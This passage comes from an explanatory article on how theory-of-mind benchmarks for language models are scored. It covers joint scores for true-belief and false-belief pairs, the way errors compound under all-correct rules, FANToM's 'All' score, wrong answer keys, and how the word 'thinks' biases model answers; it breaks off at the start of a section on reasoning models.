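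On backward-belief questions, LLaMA-65B had the same joint score as GPT-4 (40%) and the same false-belief accuracy (53%). But it got both items wrong in 31% of pairs, and its mean accuracy was only 54.5%, compared with 69.5% for GPT-4. Because guessing earns at most 25%, the joint score alone could suggest that LLaMA-65B was well above chance. It changed its answer between the two versions more often than random guessing would, but when it did, both answers were wrong nearly as often as both were right.

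Some of those double failures may not be reversals, because a model can also fail an item by giving no usable answer. This probably explains LLaMA-65B's results when Gandhi and colleagues asked it to reason step by step about forward-action questions. It got 31% of true-belief items, 19% of false-belief items and 10% of pairs right, which implies that it failed both items in 60% of pairs. It seems unlikely that the model understood the stories and systematically answered backwards. The identity still holds when unusable answers count as wrong, but researchers should report them separately, since only valid answers can show a bias.

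The joint score can rise while a model gets worse. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, searched the internal activity of Mistral-7B, a small language model, for patterns that indicated whether a statement was true and whether the character believed it. They then altered this activity while the model answered BigToM questions. The table gives the model's backward-belief results before and after one change, which pushed the activity away from the pattern for an all-knowing observer.

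| Mistral-7B | True-belief accuracy | False-belief accuracy | Mean accuracy | Joint score | Double failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91% | 22% | 56.5% | 16% | 3% |
| Altered | 50% | 37% | 43.5% | 26% | 39% |

The alteration raised the joint score by 10 points but lowered mean accuracy by 13 points. The model gave the same answer to both versions less often, which produced some more pairs with both answers right and many more with both wrong. Zhu and colleagues published the three numbers needed to see this. When a paper reports only the joint score, readers can't distinguish a model that has learned to tell the versions apart from one whose answers have merely become less consistent.

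### Newer uses of the pairs

The BigToM scores above are from 2023 and 2024, and models much smaller than LLaMA-65B have since caught up on the easier forward questions. Hu and Zhu (2026), in *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models*, found that three models with fewer than 4 billion parameters were already at ceiling on these questions, so they tested only the 200 backward-belief pairs. They reported true-belief and false-belief accuracy separately, with no joint score.

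*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does report the joint score. Its benchmark, GridToM, shows two characters moving around three rooms on a small grid, and a model receives a video, a written description or both. In the true-belief version a door stays open, so the character can see what happens in the other room, while in the false-belief version the door is closed. Li and colleagues count 1,296 pairs, but each of these is a video with its text. Pairing each true-belief item with its false-belief match gives 648 pairs, 500 of them for testing. The double failures in the table are calculated from the other three columns.

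| Respondent and input | True belief | False belief | Joint score | Double failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, video and text | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, video and text | 6.2% | 100% | 6.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, video only | 69.6% | 30.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, video only | 50.8% | 48.2% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Doubao-1.5-pro, text only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, text only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

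In four of these rows the joint score adds nothing, because at least one accuracy is 100% or very near it. It is more informative in the two video-only rows. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a small model designed for video, has an accuracy on each half close to what random guessing would earn. Guessing would get about 125 of the 500 pairs right, but this model got 2. It gave the same answer to both versions in 98% of pairs, though the answer varied by scenario, and neither accuracy nor their mean shows this.

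When GPT-4o had only the video, its true-belief accuracy rose from 6.2% to 69.6%, but its false-belief accuracy fell from 100% to 30.4%. Its joint score barely moved, and it got exactly as many pairs wrong on both items as it got right on both. This is what one would expect from a model that can't distinguish the two versions. Li and colleagues take this kind of rise in true-belief accuracy as evidence that such models do better when they get spatial information without text, but the paired results don't support that for GPT-4o.

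Li and colleagues also altered the internal activity of two models, much as Zhu and colleagues did. With video-only input, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's joint score rose from 0.4% to 16.4%, but its double failures also rose, from 1.4% to 10.8%, and its mean accuracy rose by only about 3 points.

The limits can also expose mistakes in a published table. For one altered model, Qwen2-VL with video and text, Li and colleagues give a true-belief accuracy of 60.4%, a false-belief accuracy of 97.4% and a joint score of 31.2%. These can't all be correct, since the two accuracies require a joint score of at least 57.8%. The table gives the improvement in true-belief accuracy as 33.8 points. If 33.8% were instead the altered model's true-belief accuracy, the lower limit would be exactly the reported 31.2%, so the number may be in the wrong place.

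*Think Twice* (2023) used BigToM's items but averaged accuracy over single questions, for which guessing earns 50%, rather than scoring the items as pairs. It also left out backward belief. Its scores therefore can't be compared directly with the joint scores that Gandhi and colleagues reported.

In *Jev-ToM* (October 2026), Chung, Chan and colleagues also scored each question separately. They tested Jev, a model that picks one of the options it is given and assigns each a probability instead of writing text. Jev got 89.2% of 1,200 BigToM questions right, the best result of the 12 models in the study. But half of those questions were controls, and Jev got 97.5% of them right. On the 400 belief questions, its accuracy works out at about 74.5%, compared with 68.2% for a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 65.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model they ran on a low-effort setting. They use the term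 "joint accuracy" differently, to mean choosing both the right answer and the right reason for it.

The 400 belief questions come from 50 scenarios, with eight questions each. This matches BigToM's four pairs of belief questions per scenario: forward and backward, with and without the initial belief. If Chung and colleagues chose the questions this way, the joint score must be at least twice the mean accuracy minus 100% and can't exceed the mean accuracy.

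| Model | Accuracy on belief questions | Possible joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | about 74.5% | 49% to 74.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.2% | 36.4% to 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 65.0% | 30% to 65% |

The three ranges overlap, so scoring the same answers as pairs could put the models in a different order.

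## What happens when more than two answers must be right?

In the revised version of Kosinski's test, a model must answer sixteen prompts correctly to earn one point. The test has 40 tasks, 20 about containers with unexpected contents and 20 about objects that somebody moves. Each task starts with a false-belief story and adds three true-belief versions of it, which Kosinski calls controls. He then reverses all four stories by swapping the key words, which makes eight stories, and follows each with two prompts.

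One of these tasks uses a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model completes two unfinished sentences, each serving as a prompt. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, so the model's next word shows whether it has kept track of the contents. In the second, Sam phones a friend about the bag she has just found, and the next word shows what the model expects Sam to believe. The table gives the correct answer to the second prompt and the shortcuts that lead to a wrong one.

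| Story | What Sam should believe | Shortcuts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| False belief: Sam reads the label and doesn't look inside | Chocolate | Answering with the real contents |
| Open bag: she looks inside, then reads the label | Popcorn | Repeating the label; assuming that Sam must be wrong |
| Correct label: the label says "popcorn" | Popcorn | Assuming that Sam must be wrong |
| Informed: her cousin phones and tells her what is in the bag | Popcorn | Repeating the label; assuming that Sam must be wrong; checking only whether she looked inside |

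The reversed stories again expose a model that prefers one of the two words regardless of the story. The first prompt serves as the reality question. In the control stories for the moved-object tasks, the character watches the move, hears about it by phone, or misses a move that someone then undoes.

Someone who picked one of the two words at random would get all sixteen answers right once in 65,536 attempts, and none of the shortcuts in the table would earn a point. So solving even a few tasks is good evidence that a model is doing something better than guessing or using one of these shortcuts. Pang and colleagues accept that the controls exclude simple heuristics, but want researchers to test other explanations too, such as associative learning.

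Failing a task is much weaker evidence, because a model fails whether it gets one answer wrong or sixteen. Some answers that Kosinski marked wrong were merely vague. In a story about a detective, for instance, a model might say that a container holds "valuable evidence" when the expected answer is "bullets" or "pills". He notes that follow-up prompts would probably have raised the scores somewhat.

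### How errors compound

If a model gets each answer right with probability *p*, and its answers are independent, it gets all *k* answers right with probability *p*^*k*. The table shows how quickly this probability falls as *k* grows.

| Accuracy on each answer | 2 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| 80% | 64% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 81% | 43% | 19% |
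| 95% | 90% | 66% | 44% |
| 98% | 96% | 85% | 72% |
| 99% | 98% | 92% | 85% |

When all sixteen answers must be right, improving accuracy per answer from 50% to 80% raises the score by 3 points, while improving it from 95% to 99% raises the score by 41 points.

GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks in 2023, while GPT-3-davinci-003, the model that Ullman had tested as GPT-3.5, solved 20%. If the answers were independent, these scores would imply 98.2% accuracy on each prompt for GPT-4 and 90.4% for the older model. The older model would still have made about five times as many errors, so the difference is real, but it could be a difference in how reliably the two models do the same thing rather than between a model that can usually do the task and one that usually can't.

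The same applies to GPT-4's results on the two types of task. It solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the moved-object tasks. If its answers were independent, that 30-point gap would correspond to the difference between 99.3% and 96.9% accuracy per answer.

Compounding also makes it hard to tell when an ability first appeared. A model with 80% accuracy on each prompt would solve about one task in 40. Most of the smaller and older models solved none, so it is hard to tell whether they were guessing or were right most of the time. If accuracy had risen steadily from one generation of models to the next, the all-correct score would have stayed near zero for years and then risen sharply. Kosinski also reports a correlation of 0.98 between the models' scores on the two types of task, and suggests that both depend on a single ability. Because so many of the 11 models scored at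 or near zero on both types, that correlation depends heavily on GPT-4.

Independence is only a convenient assumption, since the sixteen answers concern nearly identical stories. Without it, the most that can be said comes from counting errors. A failed task contains at least one wrong answer and at most *k*. For a mean accuracy of *m*, this gives:

max(0, 1 − *k*(1 − *m*)) ≤ all-correct score ≤ *m*

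These limits match those for pairs in the previous section when there are two answers, but they are very wide when there are sixteen. GPT-4's score of 75% is compatible with any accuracy on individual prompts from 75% to 98.4%, and the older model's 20% with any from 20% to 95%. Because these ranges overlap, the scores alone don't prove that GPT-4 answered more prompts correctly than the older model, although it almost certainly did.

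For the popcorn bag, there is a more direct way to see how one weak answer affects the total. Kosinski sampled GPT-4's answers 1,000 times for each prompt, with the randomness setting turned up, and he gives the results for ten of the sixteen prompts. GPT-4 was right at least 99.6% of the time on nine of them. On the belief prompt for the open bag, it said "popcorn" in 88.5% of samples and "chocolate" in 11.5%. Its average over the ten prompts was 98.7%, but its chance of getting all ten right in one attempt was about 87%. (For the published scores, Kosinski used the least random setting.)

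An all-correct score can also be zero because a model always fails one kind of story. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Claude got full marks on ten of the fourteen questions and zero on the other four. In those four, the character could see the object through its container or on top of it. Claude averaged 71% with reasoning on and 50% with it off. If all fourteen answers had to be right, both versions would have scored zero.

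### Did the controls expose a shortcut?

GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of Kosinski's original tasks, which had only the false-belief story and its reversal. Kosinski revised the stories after reviewers' comments, and the model's score fell to 60%. When he also required correct answers on the true-belief controls, it fell to 20%. GPT-4's score fell from 95% on the original tasks to 75% on the revised ones with controls.

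Kosinski takes GPT-3-davinci-003's collapse as a sign that the controls worked, and GPT-4's smaller fall as a sign that its answers were robust. Compounding is another possible explanation. Adding the controls raised the number of stories in each task from one to four, each paired with its reversal. Suppose the controls were exactly as hard for GPT-3-davinci-003 as the false-belief stories, and it passed each pair 60% of the time. It would then have passed all four pairs in 0.6⁴, or 13%, of tasks. It actually passed 20%, so the fall from 60% doesn't require any shortcut that true-belief stories expose. The same calculation gives a fall from 95% to 81% for GPT-4, close to its actual 75%, and some of the remaining difference may come from the revised wording.

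GPT-3-davinci-003 may still have been using shortcuts, as Ullman's alterations suggested. But to show that with Kosinski's tasks, one would need its accuracy on each control, because adding any three stories that the model sometimes got wrong would lower the all-correct score.

### The comparison with six-year-olds

According to Kosinski, GPT-4's score of 75% matched the performance of six-year-olds. The children's figures are averages on false-belief tasks from a meta-analysis of 178 studies. The children didn't have to pass three controls and four reversed stories to get credit. Kosinski acknowledges that his scoring was stricter than is usual in studies of people, but he still plots both sets of scores on the same scale.

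The stricter rule could make a large difference. A child who gets 75% of single belief questions right would get all eight belief prompts in a task right only 10% of the time, if her answers were independent and equally likely to be right on every story. Real children might do better because their answers are correlated, or worse because many start failing true-belief items at around age four. GPT-4's score can't be converted into an age until somebody gives children the whole set of stories.

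The same objection applies to GPT-3-davinci-003, which Kosinski places below three-year-olds. Its 20% score is with controls. Three-year-olds usually fail the false-belief story itself, so they would probably solve almost no tasks under his rule.

### FANToM's "All" score

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) also requires many correct answers for one point, but for a different reason. The benchmark has 256 conversations, written by a language model, in which people come and go. In one, Kailey steps out for coffee while Linda tells David and Sally that her new dog is a golden retriever. The model being tested must then answer six kinds of question about the same piece of information. The table compares GPT-4's results in June 2023 on short excerpts from the conversations with those of 11 computer science students, who answered 32 sets of questions between them.

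| Question | Form of answer | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think the dog is? | Own words | 65.3 | Not asked |
| The same question | Choice of two | 73.3 | 93.8 |
| Who knows the correct answer to "What breed is the dog?" | List of names | 37.8 | 90.6 |
| Does David know the correct answer? (repeated for each person) | Yes or no | 85.9 | Not asked |
| Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | List of names | 36.4 | 90.6 |
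| Does Sally know this? (repeated for each person) | Yes or no | 90.3 | Not asked |
| **"All": everything right except the first question** | | **12.3** | **87.5** |

All of these questions depend on who heard about the dog. Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind "illusory" if it answers only some of them correctly.

A true-belief and false-belief pair keeps the question the same but changes the story so that the correct answer changes, and the joint score measures whether a model's answer depends on what the character saw. The questions in a FANToM set take different forms but are about the same story, so the answers should all agree. The "All" score therefore shows whether the model's answer stays the same when the question is rephrased.

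"All" overlaps somewhat with matched-pair scoring, because each conversation includes people who know the information and people who don't. A model that treats everybody as knowing about the dog will wrongly include Kailey, and one that treats nobody as knowing will leave out Linda. But a model could get the whole set right by leaving out whoever says "I'm back", since "All" doesn't test it on a matching conversation in which Kailey stayed. A model could also pass every true-belief and false-belief pair in one format and still get zero on "All" because it is bad at making lists.

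GPT-4 evidently had some trouble with the list format itself. It scored about 90 on the yes-or-no questions about who knew the breed. Each conversation has about four people, and four independent judgments at 90% accuracy would give a completely correct list about two thirds of the time, but GPT-4's lists were completely correct only 36.4% of the time.

GPT-4's answers also agreed less than one would expect if they all came from a single picture of who knew what. It was right on every question about who could answer in 28.6% of sets, and on every question about who had the information in 29.0%. It scored 73.3% on the choice between two answers. If these successes were independent, GPT-4 would get all three parts right in about 6% of sets, compared with 28.6% if they overlapped perfectly. The actual figure was 12.3%, which is closer to independence. The students' mistakes clustered much more.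 Their percentages correspond to eight wrong answers, all in four of the 32 sets.

The students, however, had to get only three answers right, while a model had to get about a dozen. Kim and colleagues left out the yes-or-no questions for students because they seemed redundant for someone who had just made the lists. That seems reasonable for people, but "All" measures whether a model's answers to redundant questions agree.

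The "All" score was also unstable. When Kim and colleagues retested the same named version of GPT-4 in October 2023, its "All" score had fallen from 12.3 in June to 4.1, a loss of two thirds. No single question type lost more than about 40% of its score. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised the "All" score in both months, to 26.6 in June and 14.8 in October.

### Newer models

By 2025 the scores had risen, but unevenly. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) used 64 of the conversations and again required every answer in a set to be right. GPT-4o scored 11.1, or 40.7 when asked to reason step by step. Of the models trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek R1 scored 37.9, while o3-mini never scored above 1.9. These reasoning models scored much lower without extra instructions on how to format their answers, so a low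 "All" score may not mean that a model failed to understand what people know.

de Haan and colleagues suggest that FANToM separates reasoning models from others so sharply because the all-correct rule accentuates inconsistency. They think that these models have become more robust at finding the right solution, and haven't acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking about minds. The arithmetic above fits this well, since a modest gain in reliability is enough for a large gain in "All". The results for o3-mini don't fit so well.

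In 2026 a rerun of FANToM tested newer models on 174 of the 870 sets, chosen to preserve the benchmark's mix of questions. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 on "All", and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. These scores are far higher than GPT-4's 12.3, but the grading had also changed. The original graded answers by matching text and, for free answers, by measuring their similarity to a reference answer. The rerun used a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, which may have accepted correct answers that the old method would have rejected for their wording, but may also have made new mistakes. Wrongly rejecting one answer fails the whole set, so a grader that rejects 1% of correct answers would fail a perfect model on about 11% of sets with twelve answers each.

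The rerun compares the models with the students' 2023 score of 87.5 and concludes that the models still trail people. The models remained clearly behind on the list questions, which both groups answered. But the gap on "All" is less certain, because the comparison is between about a dozen answers and three.

The mistakes on the lists also seem to have changed. In 2023, models more often included people who didn't know something than left out people who did. In the rerun, models often left out people who had heard the information, apparently because nobody had explicitly confirmed that they knew it.

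Scores are much higher when questions are graded individually. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, tested GPT-5.4 on 18 of the conversations, and it scored 90.0 on accuracy, which doesn't require whole sets to be right. A model that got each answer right 90% of the time, independently, would get all twelve right in only about 28% of sets, so a model can score high on single questions and low on "All".

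### When the answer key is wrong

Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be errors in the benchmark. In one FANToM conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. One question is what Collin believes about Nina's knowledge of the tradition. According to the answer key, he thinks she doesn't know about it, because she wasn't there. One model in the rerun answered that he thinks she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, which is at least as good an answer.

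For a respondent who makes no mistakes, a wrong key has the same effect as a wrong answer, so the compounding table still applies. If 2% of the keys are wrong, independently of one another, mean accuracy falls to 98%, but the all-correct score falls to 96% with two answers per set, 78% with twelve, and 72% with sixteen. The all-correct score falls less when the story itself is faulty, as with Collin and Nina, because several wrong keys then fall in the same set. If 2% of stories were faulty and every other key were right, a perfect respondent would still have an all-correct score of 98%.

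Errors in the answer key lower the best models' scores the most. A model that fails most sets loses few additional points to these errors, but they may account for most of the points lost by a model that rarely makes mistakes. Scores therefore bunch together below 100%, and readers can't tell from the total how much the models could still improve.

The 2023 team had crowdworkers check the answers to the belief questions and removed the roughly 8.6% of sets that the workers marked as wrong. The workers didn't check the lists or the yes-or-no questions. The students' score of 87.5 gives some reassurance, since they couldn't have agreed with the key so often if it were wrong in a large share of sets. But 32 sets are too few to rule out errors in, say, 5% of all sets.

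Training on a benchmark can also teach a model the mistakes in its answer key. Kim and colleagues trained Flan-T5-XL, a small model, on some of the FANToM conversations, and it scored 53.7 on "All" for topics it hadn't seen, compared with 12.3 for GPT-4. Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 95.0 on single questions, ahead of GPT-5.4's 90.0. These models may have learned to track who knows what, but they had also seen many examples of the benchmark's answers to doubtful cases.

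BigToM has faulty items too. Kim and colleagues (2025) found incoherent stories and wrong answers in it, so they had 510 people answer a sample of 600 items again and kept only the 249 on which more than 90% agreed. This doesn't mean that over half of the keys are wrong, because many of the other 351 items may have been ambiguous, or the annotators may have been careless. But a wrong key on one item of a pair turns two correct answers into a split pair, which may explain some of the split pairs that counted against GPT-4 in the previous section. GPT-4o got 98.0% of the 249 remaining items right, although keeping only items that people agree on probably also removed many of the hardest ones.

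## Which half of the pair do language models fail?

Small language models mostly fail the false-belief half. Many larger ones fail the true-belief half instead, especially when the item contains the word "thinks". But several studies from 2026 found false belief harder, and most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the items and tasks.

### The Trott battery

The most detailed results come from stories that Sean Trott and colleagues published in 2023. In one of their 12 scenarios, David stores some wine in the garage and gets himself a drink from the fridge. Marta later moves the wine to the fridge. The 16 versions of each scenario combine four choices:

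- David is out when Marta moves the wine (false belief), or he watches her do it and then goes out (true belief).
- The last sentence begins "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the".
- The story mentions the garage first or the fridge first.
- The last place the story mentions is the garage or the fridge.

David leaves and returns in both the true-belief and the false-belief story, so his absence doesn't give away the answer. A model that always picks the last place mentioned gets half of the 192 items right.

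The model has to complete the last sentence. Researchers compare the probabilities it gives to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word, and count the more probable one as its answer. In the original study, 613 people each completed one story, and about 82.7% answered correctly.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran the battery on 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only 14 gave answers that depended detectably on whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. These accuracy figures combine true-belief and false-belief items, so a model that scored 74.5% could be weak on either kind.

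Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored true-belief and false-belief items separately for 17 open-weight models with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger models did better on false-belief items and worse on true-belief items. Adults also find the test battery's true-belief items slightly harder than its false-belief items, but the difference is much bigger in the models.

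### What "thinks" does to the answers

The wording of the last sentence explains much of this pattern. "David thinks" made models more accurate on false-belief items and less accurate on true-belief items. "David goes to get" did the reverse.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured these effects with a regression on the log-odds of a correct answer. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and a coefficient of *b* multiplies them by *e*^*b*. The table gives the main coefficients, each with a range that has a 95% probability of containing it.

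| Effect on the log-odds of a correct answer | Coefficient | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional billion parameters | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| "Goes to get" instead of "thinks" | −1.11 | −1.40 to −0.84 |
| Extra effect of "goes to get" on true-belief items | 2.07 | 1.70 to 2.46 |

If false-belief items are the baseline, as is usual in a regression of this form, changing the wording to "goes to get" cuts the odds of a correct answer on those items to about a third. On true-belief items, the two wording coefficients add up to 0.96, so the same change multiplies the odds by about 2.6.

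The paper's results for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, make the effect easier to see. The table gives accuracy at the end of pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The last two columns are calculated from the two accuracies.

| Parameters | Wording | False belief | True belief | Names the original place | Possible joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
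| 1 billion | thinks | 29% | 75% | 27% | 4% to 29% |
| 1 billion | goes to get | 25% | 77% | 24% | 2% to 25% |
| 7 billion | thinks | 56% | 69% | 44% | 25% to 56% |
| 7 billion | goes to get | 4% | 100% | 2% | 4% |
| 13 billion | thinks | 94% | 19% | 88% | 13% to 19% |
| 13 billion | goes to get | 54% | 90% | 32% | 44% to 54% |
| 32 billion | thinks | 98% | 35% | 81% | 33% to 35% |
| 32 billion | goes to get | 83% | 75% | 54% | 58% to 75% |

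The original place is the right answer to half of the items, so an unbiased model would name it about 50% of the time. The 7-billion model named it in 2% of the "goes to get" items, so it failed nearly every false-belief item. The 13-billion model named it in 88% of the "thinks" items, so it failed most true-belief items. Which half a model fails therefore depends mainly on which place it tends to name, and one verb phrase can change that tendency.

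The larger models were also better at telling the two stories apart. At 32 billion parameters, the two accuracies added up to well over 100% with either wording, whereas at 1 billion they barely exceeded it. So the larger models were more sensitive to what the character saw, and their true-belief accuracy fell because they had also acquired a strong tendency to name the original place.

The 13-billion-parameter model has a severe weakness on true belief with one wording and a weakness on false belief with the other. Averaging over the two wordings would hide most of this, because the averages of 74% on false belief and 54% on true belief look like a moderate weakness on true belief.

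### Why would "thinks" suggest a mistake?

Kouwenhoven et al. and Trott et al. give the same linguistic explanation. A speaker who knows that the wine is in the fridge would normally say "David *knows* it's in the fridge". Saying "David *thinks* it's in the fridge" weakly suggests that the speaker is unsure or believes David is wrong, a hint linguists call an anti-presupposition. If "thinks" often introduces mistaken beliefs in the training text, a model could learn to complete "David thinks the wine is in the" with a place where the wine isn't.

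Trott and colleagues reanalysed the human answers from 2023 and found that "thinks" also made people more likely to name the original place. The effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models, but what the character had seen affected people's answers much more than those of any model. A preference for the original place after "thinks" is therefore a normal response to English, but people are better than the models at overriding it when the story says that David watched the move.

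In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) also tested a character who can't be mistaken. They kept the same 192 stories but made the last sentence about Marta, who moved the wine herself, so the right answer is always the fridge. After "Marta thinks", the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model still gave the garage a higher probability than the fridge. It also favoured the garage more strongly when David had a false belief, although the sentence wasn't about him.

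This is good evidence that the word "thinks" can produce a false-belief answer without any reasoning about what the character saw. The model could complete sentences about where the object started, where it ended up and who moved it, so it wasn't simply confused about where the wine was. But it couldn't identify who had put the object in its original place and tended to name the other character, which is odd for a model that seems to track that person's beliefs.

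Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tried to change the answers directly. They recorded the internal activity of the 7-billion OLMo 2 model, in a version trained to follow instructions, as it read matched "thinks" and "goes to get" items. The average difference between the two gave them a "think" direction. They then added this direction to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model read a scenario that they had left out of the calculation. The effects were clearest in layers 10 to 12 of the network:

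| Item | Adding the direction | Subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |
| False belief, "thinks" | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| True belief, "goes to get" | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises |
| True belief, "thinks" | Little effect | Accuracy rises |

Seven of the eight results fit the explanation. The exception is that the model's score fell when the researchers added the direction to false-belief items that already said "thinks". The model was already near its maximum score on those items, and the researchers suggest that the redundant addition disrupted it.

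The experiment supports a causal role for the wording, but it can't isolate the meaning of "thinks" as the cause, because "goes to get" may also bias the answers. David can only "get the wine from the fridge" if it is there, so this phrase may push a model towards the real location while "thinks" pushes it away. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that their finding rests on two verbs and suggest testing others, such as "believe" and "assume".

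An example in the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) suggests that the gap between questions about belief and questions about behaviour isn't limited to stories about moved objects. Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket, and the crisps are mouldy. A model correctly says that she isn't aware of the mould, but when asked what she will do next, it often says that she will report the crisps instead of paying for them, as if she knew about the mould.

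### How later training changes the pattern

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to follow instructions, and some then train it to reason at length before answering. In the regression by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, both kinds of training raised overall accuracy (by 0.33 in log-odds for instruction-trained models and 0.74 for reasoning models), but the gains were uneven.

Instruction training gave an extra 0.37 on false-belief items with "goes to get", which made the wording matter less. Reasoning training had a penalty of 1.09 on those items and another of 0.93 on true-belief items. If the 0.74 is the gain on false-belief items with "thinks", as in the usual reading of such a regression, the penalties more than cancel it elsewhere. Reasoning training would then have helped with only one of the four kinds of item for certain, the kind that most resembles the classic test. (The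 coefficients in the text don't determine the effect on true-belief items with "goes to get".)

However, these reasoning models could not reason before responding. The researchers measured the probability of the next word, so the results show how the training changed the models' immediate responses. The ranges are also wide (0.10 to 1.39 for the overall gain), partly because only OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 had reasoning versions.

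In OLMo 2, the later training mostly helped the smaller models with false belief. It generally made little difference on true belief, but the 32-billion-parameter model became clearly worse. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that a model of that size has learned the general form of a false-belief test and matches new stories to it. They searched OLMo's training data and found none of the battery's stories, so the model can't have memorised these particular answers, but it could still have learned from the many other stories with the same plot.

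### Why do other studies find false belief harder?

Rivière and colleagues used the same battery and some of the same models, yet all seven of their models did better on true belief. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model got 64.2% of true-belief items right and 48.5% of false-belief items. The results differ because these figures are averages over all of pretraining, and they give more weight to the early stages because the researchers took snapshots at widening intervals. Late in training, the model's accuracy on true-belief items with "thinks" suddenly fell below 50%, while its accuracy on false-belief items with "goes to get" rose above 50%. By the end of pretraining it was better on false belief, as in the table above, so the two studies agree on models at the same stage.

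*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports psychological tests of 54 open-weight models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. The models averaged 77.2% on false-belief stories, lower than their 89.2% on true-belief stories. People scored 98.3% on the false-belief stories and 98.8% on the true-belief stories.

The stories come from Strachan and colleagues' study, whose true-belief items leave the character's object in its original place. A model gets these items right if it tends to name the original place or if it simply reports where the object is. The first tendency would make it fail the true-belief items in the Trott battery. The 89.2% is therefore weak evidence of whether the models can recognise that a character has learned of a change, and *CogBattery* couldn't have detected the bias that Kouwenhoven and colleagues found.

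Its false-belief results fit the Trott battery quite well. Most of the 54 models are small, and small models tend to answer with what is true rather than what the character believes. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, only two scored below people on false belief.

The models answered 29.6% of the check questions that accompany the stories correctly, compared with 67.3% for people, so some of their correct belief answers may not reflect a good understanding of the story. But people also got about a third of the check questions wrong, and the models answered in their own words under fixed scoring rules, so part of the shortfall may come from the questions or the scoring. Results on the main items also varied with how the test was presented. Accuracy ranged from 77.8% to 87.7%, and between 16 and 34 models got all 14 items right.

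### Creating a belief is a different task

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to make someone hold a particular belief. For example, a model might have to make Olivia believe that a laptop is in the desk drawer when it is in the filing cabinet. The model can move people and objects between rooms, but it can't tell Olivia anything. A true-belief goal is similar, except that Olivia's belief must be correct.

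Claude Sonnet 4.5's reported odds of achieving a false-belief goal were about a sixth of its odds for a true-belief goal. The 40 human participants also did worse on false-belief goals. Slater and colleagues point out that these goals require the model to take an extra step, keeping Olivia from seeing the truth.

The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions, which Claude only had to read and answer. In that version, the difference between false-belief and true-belief goals was no longer statistically significant (reported odds ratio 0.80, 95% range 0.42 to 1.54). So the large gap came from having to plan and act, and it doesn't conflict with the results for true-belief and false-belief questions.

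Even the figure of a sixth is slightly misleading. Tasks combined one, two or three goals, and in the regression the disadvantage of false belief shrinks by a factor of 1.286 with each goal. The published ratio of 0.16 leaves this factor out, so it describes a task with no goals at all. For the tasks that Claude actually received, the same coefficients give these ratios:

| Goals in the task | Odds ratio when acting | Odds ratio when answering questions |
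|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.71 |

A ratio below 1 means that false belief is harder. False belief was clearly harder when Claude had to act, though by less than the headline suggests. There is no sign that it was harder when Claude only had to answer questions.

Among the other models, GPT-5 achieved about 80% of the false-belief goals, compared with about 55% for people. Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model from 2024, achieved almost none, and passed only 44 of the 440 false-belief tasks even when they were posed as questions.

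### Does the answer format matter?

The Trott battery uses sentence completion, whereas chatbots are trained to answer questions, so the format might explain some of the failures. Trott and colleagues tested this with 21 instruction-trained models. Turning the sentence into a question raised average accuracy from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models didn't improve.

The format therefore has little effect on total accuracy. It could still move errors from one half of the pair to the other, since a gain on false belief and an equal loss on true belief would leave the total unchanged. This is plausible because something similar happens when models reason before they answer.

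### When models reason before answering

Kim and colleagues gave several models 600 questions from ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded version of an older set of Sally-Anne-style stories. The table shows how some of the models scored with different amounts of reasoning.

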